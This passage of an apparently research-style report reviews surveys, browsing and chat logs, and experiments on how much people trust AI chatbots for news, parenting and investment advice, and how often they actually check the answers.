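The hospital doesn't say how it recruited the parents or whether anyone else paid for the survey. If it used an online panel, people comfortable with technology were probably more likely to take part, and 81% would be too high for American parents in general.

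### How many investors use AI

The polling company Opinium surveyed 836 British investors in partnership with the Investment Association, the trade body for investment managers. The investors came from a general online survey of 2,000 UK adults in June 2026. According to Opinium's *AI and Investing*, 54% had used AI for information related to investing. The share was 78% among those aged 18 to 34 and 22% among those aged 55 or over. Of all the investors, 43% said they would use AI to choose where to invest.

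The 54% includes people who only asked what a financial term meant. No single use exceeded 14%, and only 11% had asked for investment ideas. The share of investors who could receive a biased recommendation is therefore probably well below 54%, though a biased comparison of investment platforms could also cost investors money.

Other surveys show how much the wording matters. The investment company Fidelity found that 23% of British retail investors use AI to help inform their decisions, according to Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026). Someone who once asked a chatbot to explain bonds could count as a user in Opinium's survey but not in Fidelity's. In HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026), 73% of affluent investors used AI for finance and investment, but only 12% called it the most influential factor in their latest investment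 decision. HSBC sells financial advice, so it has an interest in the finding that investors still want human judgement.

### Users trust chatbots much more than non-users do

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. The 20% mostly reflects the views of people who don't get news from chatbots, who made up 90% of the sample. Of these non-users, 17% trusted chatbot news, compared with 44% of users.

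The pattern is similar for money. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* comes from an online survey of 5,026 British adults with bank accounts, which the regulator commissioned from the research company Yonder in April 2026. Yonder used quotas to match the population. The table compares people who had used AI with people who had not. (Opinium gave no figure for non-users, but its overall figure of 45% implies one of roughly 13%.)

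| What people said they trusted | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| News from chatbots (Reuters Institute) | 44% | 17% |
| AI to explain things clearly (FCA) | 75% | 19% |
| AI to avoid giving misleading information (FCA) | 23% | 3% |
| Chatbots for investment guidance (Opinium) | 72% | about 13% |

Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots. In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, about three-quarters of Americans who don't use chatbots gave doubts about the chatbots' accuracy as a major or minor reason. Good experiences may also increase trust among people who start using them. Researchers can't separate these two effects by surveying each person only once.

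How much users say they trust AI also depends heavily on the survey question. Most AI users in the FCA's survey trusted AI to explain things clearly, but fewer than a quarter trusted it to avoid misleading them.

Unlike the experiments on trust, the same survey asked about commercial bias. In it, 63% of people were highly concerned that wider use of AI in financial services would lead to recommendations that benefit companies rather than them. Many people are therefore aware of the risk in principle, even though few noticed the sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. However, some respondents may have been thinking of a bank's own assistant rather than ChatGPT.

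Young investors are more trusting. In July 2026 the FCA used the survey platform Attest to question 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 46% for the press. The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated.

### What people say about checking

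In the Lurie survey, 50% of parents said they always double-check AI parenting advice before following it, 41% said sometimes and 9% said never. In the FCA's survey, 62% to 80% of people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, depending on the product, said they had compared the AI's advice with other sources.

These figures may be too high. People forget what they did, and parents may say they always double-check because they want to seem responsible. "Double-check" could also mean anything from reading a paediatrician's website to asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

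People can also agree that caution is needed and still be willing to act without it. In the FCA's survey of young investors, 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI refers to, but 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on its output. The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have given both answers.

Self-reports may understate influence too. Only 14% to 25% of the people who shopped with AI's help said they had followed its suggestion, and 2% to 6% said they had ignored it. The remaining people, more than 70%, reported neither. Some of them may have compared three products that the AI had picked, in which case it had already narrowed their options.

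### What usage logs show

Browsing logs avoid the problems of memory and self-presentation that affect surveys. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used logs from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They found that people visited an outside website from ChatGPT in 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same household's use of both services.

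They also found that 74.4% of households using ChatGPT never clicked through to a website in ten months. This isn't strong evidence that most people never check, because households averaged only about seven recorded ChatGPT sessions. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of a click, a household with seven sessions would have a 68% chance of never clicking (0.946⁷). Households that used Google averaged about 211 searches, so they had far more opportunities to click.

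A session without a click doesn't necessarily mean that the user left an answer unchecked. The user may have asked for help with a letter, given up on the task or opened another site separately. The records don't include the questions, so Shi and colleagues couldn't identify the sessions in which someone asked for facts.

Such records could miss much of the checking people do. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, many participants checked ordinary websites, but only about 1% of those visits came through the chatbot's links, probably in part because the page also had a web search button.

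Shi and colleagues found that people's searches rose for about four weeks after they started using ChatGPT, then fell to about 39% below their earlier average by weeks 20 to 30. The initial rise could include some searches to check ChatGPT's answers, but it could also come from a new project that required both ChatGPT and a search engine. The later fall doesn't rule out regular checking, since people may have stopped searching for things they now asked ChatGPT.

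Chat logs can show whether users question an answer within the conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January and found that users checked facts in 8.7% of them, questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%. The last figure is mildly encouraging, because users have to notice missing context to catch an omission. But Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded people who asked one question and left. It also couldn't see checks outside the chat, and many of the conversations were about coding or writing, where there may have been few facts to check.

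Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on references at most about 12% of the time, while their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the result is useful because the task gave every student a reason to check the answers.

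None of these logs is a good test of whether parents check as often as they say. Half of the parents in the Lurie survey said they check every time, and about 41% of Yazan and colleagues' participants actually did. But only 9% of the parents said they never check, while 32% of the participants never visited an ordinary website. Parents may be more careful about their children than paid participants are about trivia, or they may overstate how careful they are.

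### Why people who report low trust still follow chatbots

The low trust people report in surveys seems hard to reconcile with experiments such as those by Shaw and Nave and by Greubel and colleagues, in which most people who consulted a chatbot followed its bad advice.

Part of the explanation is that the surveys and experiments sampled different people. Population averages include many people who never use chatbots, whereas more than half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used one every day. It is therefore fairer to compare the experiments with the 44% of news users or 72% of investors who express trust than with the 20% of the general public. This can't explain everything, because even among users, only 23% trusted AI not to mislead them.

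People may also judge the individual answer rather than the technology. Someone can believe that chatbots are often wrong and still find a particular answer about a game convincing. Zheng and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the assistant's questions made people accept faulty recommendations more often without changing their general trust in it.

Convenience is another likely reason. Among investors who had used AI when they first started investing, 43% told Opinium they did so because it was free and 41% because it was quick and convenient, while 31% felt more comfortable asking AI than a person. Zaino describes research by So, Sussman and Yang in which people rated human advisers as more competent, but embarrassment could make them more willing to confide in an AI. A business owner who is ashamed of a bad investment might therefore ask a chatbot without thinking it is the better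 adviser.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people whose stated trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer. They were also more likely to accept its correct answers. The researchers measured trust after the questions, though, so participants' experience with the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need survey responses and logs from the same people. They could ask a representative sample how much they trust chatbots, then, with their consent, record their chats and browsing for several months. After randomly selected chatbot answers, they could ask how much the person trusted that answer, and later find out what the person did.

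If differences between users and non-users explain most of the gap, it should shrink when the researchers look only at users. If people judge each answer separately, their rating of an answer should be a better predictor of whether they follow it than their general trust in chatbots. If convenience matters most, people should often follow answers they rated poorly, especially when checking would take a long time. The researchers could also use the browsing records to see how many of those who say they always double-check actually do.
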